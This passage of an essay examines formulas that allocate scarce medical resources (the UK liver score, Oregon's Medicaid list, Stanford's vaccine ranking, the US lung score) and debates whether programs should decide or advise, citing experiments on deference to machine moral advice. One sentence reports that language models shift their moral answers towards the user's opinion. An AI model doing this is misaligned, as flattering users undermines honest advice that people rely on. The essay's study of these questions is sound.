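The other prediction had a stranger fault, which *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to in *The Lancet*. The program predicted that a patient on the waiting list with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Longer predicted survival on the list lowers a patient's score, and in the scheme's first three years patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score.

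The program used one set of equations for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, each fitted to different records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set could then be reasonable for its own group and still give absurd results when someone compares the two. Reading the equations wouldn't reveal this, so someone had to invent a patient and run the program twice, once with "no cancer" and once with "cancer".

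An earlier medical model, which hospitals never used, made the same kind of mistake. It predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of complications. Those patients had done better in the data because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the prediction would have stopped sending them to intensive care.

Defenders of the liver score replied in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's summary beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues pointed out that young patients with cancer have more stable livers, and that early transplants often go badly for them because the cancer returns. This explains why cancer patients as a group might survive longer on the list, but not why a cancer diagnosis should add to the predicted life of a patient whose test results stay the same. In another reply, Qu and Schmelzle argued that MELD, a severity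 score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. That seems a fair point, since a hospital that drops one formula usually has to adopt another. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe answered for the critics that July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023).

### Warnings, and a patient who found the formula by accident

A patient group spotted the age problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began, but the scheme still used a five-year limit. In comments sent through official channels, the group said the limit would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. It added that a long wait does more harm to a young adult's career and family life, and that young adults, unlike children, would have to compete with every other adult on the list.

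In 2019, a paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's advisory group on livers said the new scheme "may disadvantage selected cohorts of patients". That September, while staff were updating the rules for kidneys and pancreases, an untested change got into the liver program. For eight days it altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver, until staff removed it.

When the scheme started, patients on the list were due to get a letter about it, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, a notice from PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis. But in November 2023 the Financial Times told the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, her liver doctors lacked basic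 knowledge of the score, and health officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She came to understand it well enough after finding a web page, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, where she could enter a patient's details and watch the score change.

She also discovered that no doctor could override the score and that she had nowhere to appeal. A national panel hears appeals about who may join the waiting list, but a successful appeal doesn't raise a patient's priority. A transplant centre can turn down a liver for the patient the program selects, but it normally can't give that liver to another of its patients, even if it thinks that patient needs it more.

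Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest this is slightly too strong, since some younger patients with very severe disease could. Trivedi also said that patients found the bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people's disease more often came from habits such as drinking. The score does not account for how patients developed the disease. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking, and they think this is partly why formulas tend towards utilitarianism.

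### Repairs by committee

The organisation did change the formula, but slowly. The technical paper *National Liver Offering Scheme*, which shares its title with NHS Blood and Transplant's web page on the scheme, reports that "some unexpected results occurred" when the organisation's statisticians set out to update the estimates behind the score. They traced the problem to the model's baseline year of registration, which the program had set to the earliest year in the data. In spring 2021 the advisory group agreed to use the most recent period, 2013 to 2016, instead. New estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. The revision kept the five-year limit but, according to Narayanan and colleagues, corrected the bias against cancer patients.

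The next change came on 23 May 2023. Until then, the score for patients without cancer had depended partly on whether they were in hospital. This helped to predict survival, but staff set its weight to zero after the committees that oversee the scheme discussed it. The formula therefore depended on people's judgment about which predictors should affect who got a liver, as well as on statistics.

### The livers outside the score

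The score covers only some liver transplants, because the national scheme offers only livers from donors who die after a brain injury. The other donors are those whose hearts have stopped, and their livers go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants in the UK between March 2018 and September 2025. Of these, 1,699 used livers from the second group. Leaving out the first wave of COVID-19, offers to patients named by the score led to only 2,389 transplants, a little over a third of the total. The rest went to children, people with sudden liver failure, patients who got a liver that others had declined, and a few smaller groups. One of those smaller groups is patients with less common reasons for a transplant. The program sends them a random 10% of the livers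 that reach this stage, and for them waiting time does count.

Doctors have used the livers they control to help patients whom the score disadvantages. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls these livers a lifeline for some patients with PSC, because doctors can use them to offset the disadvantage and shorten the wait. Doctors usually diagnose PSC when people are in their twenties or thirties, so many of these patients are young enough to lose points for their age.

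The charity doesn't say how many patients this helped. It is an unreliable remedy, because a patient's chances depend on which centre they attend and how its doctors see the problem. But it gives doctors a way to act on a judgement that the national program can't take into account, and it may become more important. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, reports in *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* that 727 people donated livers after their hearts had stopped in the year to March 2025, and that surgeons transplanted only 309 of those livers. Pumping oxygenated blood through the liver before removing it could allow about 150 more transplants a year.

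### Did the score save lives?

The case for the score starts with fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the scheme's team tested it. They built one model of survival on the list and one of survival after a transplant, then simulated who would have received past livers under each model alone and under the two combined. They compared deaths and years of life, and the combination gave the best results. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after a transplant did not suffer. Even Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saved more lives than the one it replaced.

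It is harder to know how much of the improvement came from the score. The old system offered livers to regional centres, and the new one began offering them nationwide on the same day it began using the score. A national list could save lives under almost any sensible rule, because a very sick patient in Leeds can then get a liver from Plymouth. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, together with a better measure of need, explains the improvement.

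The early gain also looks less secure over a longer period. Before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. For each year's new patients since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The two-year figure was 12 to 14% before the scheme and has been 9 to 14% since. Outcomes were therefore much better than under the old system in some years but no better in others. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the comparison could overstate or understate the scheme's effect. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

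The age effect can also be defended. After the scheme began, older patients received more of the livers and younger patients fewer, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups. If older patients are more likely to die at the same level of illness, a system that puts need first should favour them. A defender could say that the score helped identify patients whose need the blood tests hadn't shown. This defence depends on whether the predictions are right, and the records behind them are short and may be biased. It also treats the score as a measure of need, although the score's official purpose includes gaining years of life.

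A falling death rate is not enough to judge the formula by, because it doesn't measure what waiting is like. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, acknowledges that fewer people now die on the list but asks for quality of life to count as well. One patient had waited more than three years and could do little but nap on the sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient wrote. Someone who is miserable but stable will survive for a long time without a transplant, and that survival lowers their score.

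### What the 2025 review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a review, led by the liver specialist Doug Thorburn, and the charity PSC Support responded to a late draft in September 2025. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need, which would count other clinical factors and quality of life as well as the risk of death. According to the draft, though, nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. It recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable in the score. It also recommended giving patients a tool to calculate their own priority and starting an appeals process immediately. PSC Support was alarmed to read that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

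The most debatable proposal is to stop using age in the program. Two equally ill patients aged 30 and 65 would then get similar predictions, which would remove most of the visible unfairness. But if the older patient would in fact die sooner, the program's predictions would be wrong. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this approach, although they think it is the easiest to defend to the public. They also suggest collecting better data, or adjusting the results until the ages of liver recipients match what society considers fair.

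Counting more years, as the patient groups suggest, would put older patients at a disadvantage. In the example of the two patients, a lifetime score would favour the younger one by 32 to 14, and a 65-year-old might seldom reach the top of the list. Better data can improve predictions over five years or forty, but people would still have to decide how many of those years should count.

Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe appears to be the I. A. Rowe who co-wrote the critique in *The Lancet*.

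A rule can disadvantage the young without using 28 variables. Under the UK's rules for hearts, adults had priority over children for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. After pressure from doctors and families over children who waited five times as long as adults, the same organisation said in December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

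### Oregon's list

Oregon's formula ranked treatments, and through them the people who needed those treatments. In 1989 the state decided to offer Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to put the treatments in order so that legislators could draw a line and fund everything above it. Its first list, in May 1990, had about 1,600 entries. Each one's place depended on

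cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

with the lowest results at the top.

David Hadorn, a doctor who examined the list in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1991, gave the example that made it notorious. The list ranked capping a tooth one place above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman if nobody treats it. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. The surgery cost about $4,000 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both came to just under $120 per unit of benefit.

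Much of the data was rough, but better data would not have removed the problem. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth, and by the formula's measure the total benefit would be nearly equal. That could be right as a statement about value for money, but hardly anyone thinks it follows that the state may as well cap the teeth. Hadorn attributed this reaction to the "rule of rescue", the strong sense that we must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger if we can. The sixth resident in the care home had a similar complaint, except that here the many small benefits outweighed a death.

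The commission gave up on the formula. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as care that prevents death and leads to full recovery, and ranked the categories by importance. Within each category it ranked treatments by estimated benefit, and then its members moved individual treatments by hand where the order looked wrong. The new list was much easier to accept, though outsiders could no longer check it by redoing the calculations. The corrections seem to have improved the list, but this case doesn't show whether such corrections usually improve on a formula.

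In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan. The state had taken its quality-of-life ratings from a telephone survey, and officials thought the ratings might undervalue the lives of disabled people. Oregon revised its method, won approval in 1993 and started the programme the next year.

### Seven doctors out of 1,300

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals had about 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for their first round, and they used a formula to rank staff for them. More than 1,300 of their doctors were residents and fellows, who were still in training and did much of the work on the wards. ProPublica reported that the formula selected seven of them. Some of the staff it selected instead were working from home.

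The formula was simple, and MIT Technology Review published it within days. Staff got points for their age (with extra for the oldest and youngest), for how common infection was in their job and department, and for their category in the state's guidelines. Most residents fell between the age groups that got extra points. They also moved between departments, so many had no fixed department to use in the calculation. The formula didn't measure how much time a person spent with infected patients, although that contact was the main reason for putting hospital staff first.

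When residents protested, a manager told them that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks and that it clearly hadn't worked right. Managers apologised and changed the plan almost at once, whereas the liver scheme was first revised after four and a half years. The difference probably has more to do with who lost out than with the formulas. Stanford's residents worked in the same building, could see that only seven of them had been chosen, and knew whom to complain to. Young liver patients were scattered across the country and very ill, and some didn't know that they had a score. Stanford could have avoided the protest by running the formula on the staff list and counting the residents before sending out the invitations.

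### Weights chosen partly in public

American transplant officials have tried to settle some of these arguments before a formula takes effect. Under their older rules, patients fell into bands, for example by distance from the donor, and someone just outside a boundary could lose to a much less sick patient just inside it. "Continuous distribution" replaces the bands with one score that adds up points for several goals. The first organ was the lung, from 9 March 2023. Out of 100 points, a patient can get up to

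- 25 for the risk of dying on the waiting list
- 25 for expected survival after the transplant
- 20 for being under 18
- 15 for having a blood type, height or immune system that makes a match harder to find
- 10 for how easily the lungs can reach them
- 5 for having once donated an organ

To help set these weights, officials invited patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the goals two at a time and say which mattered more, and by how much. The committee in charge combined the answers with simulations and made the final choice itself. Unlike the Moral Machine's visitors, the participants knew their answers would help shape a real policy.

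The published weights also make the moral choices easy to see. The lung score, like the liver score, counts only the first five years after the transplant, which on its own would give a child no credit for the decades beyond. The 20 points for being under 18 partly make up for this, and anyone who thinks 20 is too many can object. A 30-year-old gets none of those points, so the age problem remains for young adults.

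Public involvement did not prevent mistakes either. Within months of the launch, officials saw that patients with blood type O were getting fewer lungs than expected, and they changed the points for blood type that September. Public involvement can also be slow. Narayanan and colleagues point to the American kidney formula, where public participation uncovered flaws that the developers had missed, but the process took ten years, and a far worse system stayed in place throughout.

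The plan to extend continuous distribution to every organ is moving slowly. In 2024 the network that runs American transplants was still developing versions for the liver, kidney, pancreas and heart (OPTN, 2024). *Current policy & guidance* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, still describes the older approach for livers, which starts with the most urgent patients within a certain distance of the donor's hospital. American liver patients have a protection that Meredith lacked. If the standard score doesn't reflect how ill a patient is, the doctor can ask a national board for an exception, and can appeal if the board refuses (OPTN, *Further enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*).

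The UK may take a similar route for lungs. Its transplant centres currently use different methods to choose among their less urgent patients. By early 2024, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, researchers in Newcastle were simulating several possible policies on past patients and asking people in the transplant community which one best matched their views. People surveyed this way can see who would get the lungs under each policy before they choose. The patient group that objected to the liver score in 2015 had to work out that score's effects for itself.

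## Should the system decide, or only advise?

The UK's liver score decides who gets the first offer of a liver, and no doctor can change the order. When members of Oregon's commission disliked where a treatment stood on their second list, they moved it by hand. Some writers on machine ethics would let a program decide, and others would let it only advise. A third group would have it question people or help them talk, rather than rank options at all. People could also settle a rule together in public and then let a program apply it without exceptions.

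### Letting the program decide

People make moral choices badly enough for a program to look attractive. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, point out that we overlook relevant facts, depart from principles we sincerely hold, and fail to act on our own conclusions. In one of their examples, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. The comparison is loose, since quarantine does little against malaria, which mosquitoes spread. Still, people seem to react more strongly to rare disasters than to a steady loss of life, and a program that counted expected deaths would give each death the same weight.

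A program also works as well at three in the morning as at noon. It can apply the same standard to a stranger and to the hospital director's cousin, and nobody can sway its rankings with personal favors.

But people can still lobby whoever writes the formula. In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 44 papers and found concern that hospitals or insurers might skew a program's predictions to suit their budgets. A skewed formula affects everyone it ranks, whereas a doctor who does favours harms a few patients. People can lobby language models more directly, because the models' moral answers shift towards the user's opinion.

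The obvious safeguards are to make the program's principles explicit and to limit what it may decide. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, argue that people should be able to read and audit the principles, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently lack a consensus. They expect ethicists to agree in many areas where autonomous machines will work, such as assisted driving and care for the elderly. They think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

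The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver. They score taking over and leaving the driver alone on five duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. If the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, the right action is to take over, which scores 2 higher than leaving the driver alone on staying in lane and 2 lower on autonomy. If the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, the right action is to leave the driver alone. The Andersons derive a general principle from six such cases.

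Even on this apparently easy subject, the principle has the same gap as GenEth's principle for medicine reminders, because two actions can each be preferable to the other. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, taking over does better at staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone does better at preventing harm. Under the principle, either advantage is enough to make an action preferable. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. On a real road, someone would have to find and fix such a gap before a driver encountered it.

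The Andersons' consensus condition would keep a system from making many group decisions. METHAD's developers left justice out of their program because experts and countries disagree about what counts as a fair share. A program that met the condition might take over a drifting car, but it could not choose which of three patients gets the last intensive-care bed.

### Keeping the program as an adviser

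Anderson and colleagues started with advisory systems partly because the public would accept them more readily, users could supply the facts, and the system could hand disputed dilemmas back to the user. They also pointed out that an adviser leaves people as the only moral agents and is easier to build because it can serve a small group of users in a limited set of situations.

In *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), Susan Leigh Anderson gives another reason for having the system only advise. People can build an adviser without judging the machine's own ethical status, which she expects to be particularly difficult to do.

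These arguments mostly support starting with systems that only advise, which the team saw as a first step towards machines that follow ethical principles on their own. Better sensors would weaken the argument about facts, and the public may get used to machines that act alone. Only the argument from disagreement could justify limiting systems to advice permanently, and only for dilemmas that stay disputed.

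A more lasting argument is that someone has to answer for the choice. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, uses the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina's distinction between using an intelligent system to help with a decision and handing it a decision that affects people's lives. He grants that a program could learn from how people judge. In one psychological model, we react at once to a person's character, the act and its consequences, so we judge a kind person's lie that gets someone hurt differently from a criminal's honest statement that sets another criminal free. But we can't infer how people should judge from how they do, and copying their judgments would not make a decision legitimate. For that, Lozano wants the people affected to take part in the discussion, the system to be transparent, and someone to be accountable for it.

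A program can't appear before an inquiry, apologise or resign. If a hospital lets it decide, a family with a complaint may find that everyone they speak to only followed the ranking. Sarah Meredith had much the same experience with her liver score. If the program only advises, people can also consider facts it has no field for, such as the care home's promise of quiet nights.

But a manager who signs whatever the program recommends is responsible in name only. Researchers have tested how readily people defer to such advice and whether human reviewers catch errors, and the case for having the system only advise depends heavily on what they found. Even a nominal signature gives one person a reason to check the ranking, since she will be blamed if it is wrong, and it means the family knows whom to ask.

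### An adviser that uses its user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu have a low opinion of human judgement, but the "artificial moral advisor" they propose would only give advice. Users would enter their moral values, or answer questions from which the system could work out a set of rules. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well each fits those values. A user who cares about animals might ask for a restaurant and get a list of places that don't serve intensively farmed meat. A government facing an epidemic could ask for the most effective policy that respects privacy as far as possible.

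The design adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, is consistent, and has no personal interests or passions to distort the verdict. Firth's observer gives one verdict for everybody, whereas the artificial adviser works out what a user ought to do given that user's own principles.

A psychopath could therefore get excellent advice on how to act on psychopathic values. Giubilini and Savulescu would prevent this with "moral filters", basic limits chosen with the help of experts, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the filters would be wrong in rare cases, such as when stealing would save someone from starving. They also expect the adviser to give some unwelcome answers. A user who claims to be a utilitarian might learn that she should give half her income to charity.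 She could give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. They count this as a benefit because it makes people test their principles against their judgements about particular cases.

For a hospital board, it is unclear whose principles "your" refers to. Nine members with nine sets of values would need a rule for combining them, and different rules can pick different options. The board might get more from running the adviser once for each member and comparing the rankings. If every member's values led to the same plan, the members could stop arguing about values. If the rankings differed, they would at least know that their disagreement was not only about the facts.

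*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and that people don't always know their own values. The kidney studies support this, since many participants changed their answers within two weeks. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, worry more that people who accept verdicts without reasons get less practice at moral judgement, just as people who always follow a GPS lose their sense of direction. If the adviser then becomes unavailable, they are no better at judging than before, and may be worse. The GPS comparison makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that moral skill fades in the same way. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that surprising advice makes people think, though this helps only users who stop to question the advice.

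### Asking questions instead of ranking

Landes and colleagues want programs to inspire people instead of acting as authorities. Suppose Rahij sees that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who then believes it because she trusts him, or he can point at the window so she sees it herself. A moral program that works the second way would present questions and considerations, and leave the conclusion to its user.

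Lara and Deckers designed their Socratic assistant for this purpose. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes a later version called SocrAI, a chatbot that keeps questioning its users so that they learn to examine their own beliefs. For groups, Robbins and Wallace's 2007 proposal for a decision aid includes the roles of facilitator and interaction coach. A program in one of these roles might ask the hospital board how many patients could survive a two-hour transfer, or point out that nobody has mentioned the families without cars.

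A questioner has a large advantage over an authority because it doesn't need to be reliable. In another of Landes and colleagues' examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her new paper. He hasn't read the paper, but the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a chatbot whose rankings nobody should trust could still ask a question that exposes a flaw in the board's plan.

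The assistant's questions can still steer people. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to assess whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible, which seems to require the assistant to have some moral content of its own. A facilitator that asks five questions about cost and one about pain is not neutral either. But people can probably resist a slanted question more easily than a ranking, because they still have to supply the answer.

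The larger problem is the purpose of the questioning, which Landes and colleagues say is more to make people better moral agents than to get them to do the right thing. A patient whom the board sends two hours away would reasonably reverse those priorities. The reply is that people who understand their reasons tend to judge new cases better, so patients should also benefit over time. This is convincing for a winter plan, which a board can discuss for a week, but much less so for a liver that surgeons must transplant within hours.

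### Agreeing on the rule, then letting it run

People who can depart from a ranking can do so to favour a friend. A doctor with that freedom can nearly always find some duty that favours the patient she likes. Anderson and colleagues objected to this kind of rationalising in Ross's theory. Even doctors who aren't corrupt can be biased, as Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that racist intuitions distort the judgements even of people committed to equality. Knowing about a bias doesn't cure it, because people can't tell how much it has affected them and may overcorrect.

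The remedy is to debate the rule before anyone knows whom it will help, then apply it to everyone. A program would make each decision, but its authority would come from the people who agreed on the rule. This debate could meet Lozano's demand for public dialogue without a new discussion for every patient. The American lung score comes fairly close to this approach, since patients and the public helped set its weights before it took effect.

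However, a rule can have flaws that people at a public meeting would not notice. The equations behind the UK's liver score predicted that cancer would lengthen patients' lives on the waiting list, a result nobody had voted for. Young patients objected to the five-year limit before the scheme began, but the limit stayed. A strict ban on exceptions leaves patients subject to such mistakes until a committee fixes them.

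Defenders of strict rules can answer that a successful complaint should change the rule for everybody. That keeps treatment equal, but the change may come too late for the patient who complained. The United States has a better arrangement for liver patients, whose doctors can ask a national board for an exception. The board still uses discretion, but the doctor who knows the patient can't grant the exception alone.

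This approach suits recurring choices, where the same people would otherwise face constant pressure to do favours. It is much less useful to a board planning for a single hard winter, because the members who wrote the rule would already know which plan it favoured.

### Why is it worse to take a moral verdict on trust?

An adviser is most useful when its users can't work out the answer themselves. In medicine, it isn't odd for a patient to take a pill because her doctor recommends it. But Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions, and thinks something is wrong with relying on it even if the answers are true. He still thinks deferring may be much better than doing wrong when someone can't easily learn the right answer any other way, though it would be better still to know without deferring.

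If a man with amnesia discovers what he used to think his wife's name was, he should probably believe it. But if he discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to take up the belief again for that reason alone. His old self had no motive to deceive him, so fear of a bad source can't fully explain why this seems odd.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, attributes the difference to the fact that a bare verdict doesn't give a person an understanding of why an act is wrong. To have that understanding, she must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. People acquire these abilities through practice. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing,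 but he is following an instruction rather than acting on what he owes his customers.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath sees a puzzle here for people who believe in objective moral facts. In a passage quoted in *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012), she observes that we readily defer to experts about deep and unobvious facts about the physical world. If there were moral facts of that kind, some people would be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to experts about geography.

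Sliwa thinks relying on someone else's moral judgement is no more peculiar than relying on their judgement about other things. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, and they ask a friend. They have good reason to trust the friend's judgement over their own, because they stand to gain from one answer and the friend may be better at judging what is fair. A doctor might ask a colleague to read an X-ray for the same reasons, if the patient is her friend or she has seen few similar X-rays.

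According to Sliwa, the disturbing examples have something else wrong with them. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer. A woman who stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and accepts a friend's word that it is has little reason to expect anyone to be a reliable source, because the question is so controversial.

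David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that, other things being equal, we must minimise our risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty. Suppose someone gets a certain kind of case right seven times in ten, and an adviser gets it right nine times in ten. If she insists on her own judgement, she triples her risk of wronging somebody. Enoch traces the remaining unease about deferring to our emotions. Roughly, a decent person responds emotionally to the suffering itself, and she doesn't get that response from only being told that something is wrong.

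Philosophers have not settled whether people should defer to others on moral questions. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that something is wrong with moral deference but rejects all the main explanations, including the one based on understanding. Enoch's argument for deference seems hard to resist when a mistake would harm other people, provided that the adviser is more reliable. Hills points out that nobody accredits moral experts. Howell replies that we could check an adviser on questions we can judge ourselves, then trust it on others.

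### Trusting a program on other people's behalf

METHAD agreed with its ethicists on 75% of the cases outside its training set. If those ethicists were right, a clinician who agreed with them more often than that would be more likely to do wrong if she deferred to METHAD. Enoch's argument would then imply that she should ignore the program.

What the program contributes also matters. Howell finds little wrong with trusting someone about the facts behind a moral choice, such as how much an animal can suffer. He is somewhat troubled when a person asks a priest to work out what her own values imply, and more troubled if she doesn't know which values the priest is using. He thinks adopting a new value on someone's word is worst. A program that predicts survival offers only facts, and Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser applies its user's own values. A general chatbot might do any of these things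 in one answer, and a user who can't see its weights may adopt a new value without realising it.

Sliwa's comparison with a trusted friend only partly holds. A program has no stake in who gets the bed, which removes one source of bias, although its training may have introduced others. People can probably learn more about a friend's judgement from her reasons than they can about how a chatbot produced its ranking from the reasons it gives. Groups also tend to want help with disputed questions of fairness, and Sliwa doubts that people can find a reliable source on those.

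Some of the philosophers' worries about deferring to a program matter less when a committee defers. The patients, who bear the risk if the committee chooses badly, don't need its members to become more virtuous. A committee that rejects a more reliable program because it wants to exercise its own judgement puts those patients at greater risk.

But the committee also owes those people an explanation. A patient who hears only that the program put her fourth doesn't learn why three others came first. To explain why, someone on the committee needs the abilities that Hills describes, including being able to say how the answer would change if the case were slightly different. It may be enough if one member can explain the moral reasons and the others can question them, just as committees already rely on a doctor for the prognosis and a lawyer for the law.

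A committee can also follow a ranking without believing it. Howell separates deferring in action from deferring in belief. For example, he might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view of whether it suits him. He suspects that deferring in action is more of a problem in morality than in style. But a member who thinks a publicly agreed rule has picked the wrong patient can have a good reason to follow it, just as a voter can accept an election that her candidate lost. Her reason is that everyone agreed to be bound by the rule, so she doesn't have to treat the program as a moral expert.

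### What clinicians say

Doctors seem wary of such programs, though the best evidence is about a slightly different tool. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) asked 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany to imagine a hospital program that predicts the wishes of patients who can't speak for themselves and have left no valid instructions. Such a program would not rank options by a moral standard, so the answers are only a rough guide to what doctors would think of METHAD. The respondents also came from an online panel of doctors who had volunteered for surveys.

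On the whole, they did not reject the program, but they were sceptical, and they agreed that it would have to be explicable. These were the most common hopes and fears in their written comments:

| Hopes | Doctors | Fears | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Less humane decisions | 146 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Too much reliance on the program | 55 |
| Better procedures | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

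Speed and objectivity are also the main attractions of letting a program decide. One doctor worried about the objectivity, because patients are entitled to make irrational decisions. Another feared that a program would discriminate against disabled people, since many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, but disabled people often report a good quality of life and want full treatment.

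The doctors thought more highly of human ethics consultation. About 82% had access to it, and 92% of those without it saw a need for it. One explained that a consultation lets staff and relatives step back from the pressures of time and money and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it. Similar reasons support a program that only asks questions. But about 40% of the doctors with access to consultation had never used it, so a slow and thoughtful process may not reach many patients.

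Benzinger and colleagues' 2023 review of the academic debate covered papers found by September 2022, only one of which was based on empirical research. Supporters hoped for more accurate predictions and less strain on relatives who have to decide for a patient. Critics feared that programs would reduce moral deliberation to statistical correlations, repeat existing biases and weaken doctors' ethical skills. The German doctors considered it a requirement that users can understand how a program reached its answer, but most of the papers did not discuss this.

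## Do people defer to a machine's moral advice?

Fifty-five of the 400 German doctors feared that people would rely too much on a program that predicts patients' wishes. Experiments on moral advice from machines partly support this fear. Participants usually move towards the advice, often about as far as they would for a human adviser, and many do so even though they say they distrust a machine's moral judgement. But most of these experiments asked people to judge invented dilemmas alone, so they are weak evidence about how committees would respond.

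### Advice from an algorithm that copies criminals

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*Zombies in the Loop?*, 2022) ran three online experiments in March 2021 and analysed the answers of 1,593 people in the United States. Each participant imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger more suitable for a job but felt obliged to her friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or a health official with one place to fill on the waiting list for kidneys. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. They then marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they leaned towards the stranger.

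In the first experiment, some participants had a human adviser and others had an algorithm that supposedly imitated impartial human advisers. People told by the algorithm that favouring the friend was acceptable leaned 13 points further towards the friend than people told it was unacceptable. For the human adviser, the difference was 16 points. The share who chose to favour the friend rose from 20% to 34% with the algorithm and from 23% to 43% with the person. The team found no statistical difference between the two advisers, but the measurement was rough, and the human's influence could have been up to 13 points stronger than the algorithm's or up to 7 points weaker.

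In the second experiment, the team told participants that nobody knew how the algorithm arrived at its advice. The advice still moved them by 11 points on average, though it made little difference to those filling the kidney place. In the third, the algorithm supposedly imitated convicted criminals. It still influenced participants, but they ignored the same advice when it came from a convict. This difference is hard to justify, because a copy of a criminal's moral judgement should be no better than the original. Krügel and his co-authors suspect that people wanted help with an uncomfortable choice and assumed that the algorithm was sound, though the experiments didn't test this.

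People also follow a machine's advice to do things they know are wrong. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) gave 1,572 people a chance to gain from dishonesty. Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased it as much when a program had written the advice as when a person had, even when people knew the source.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

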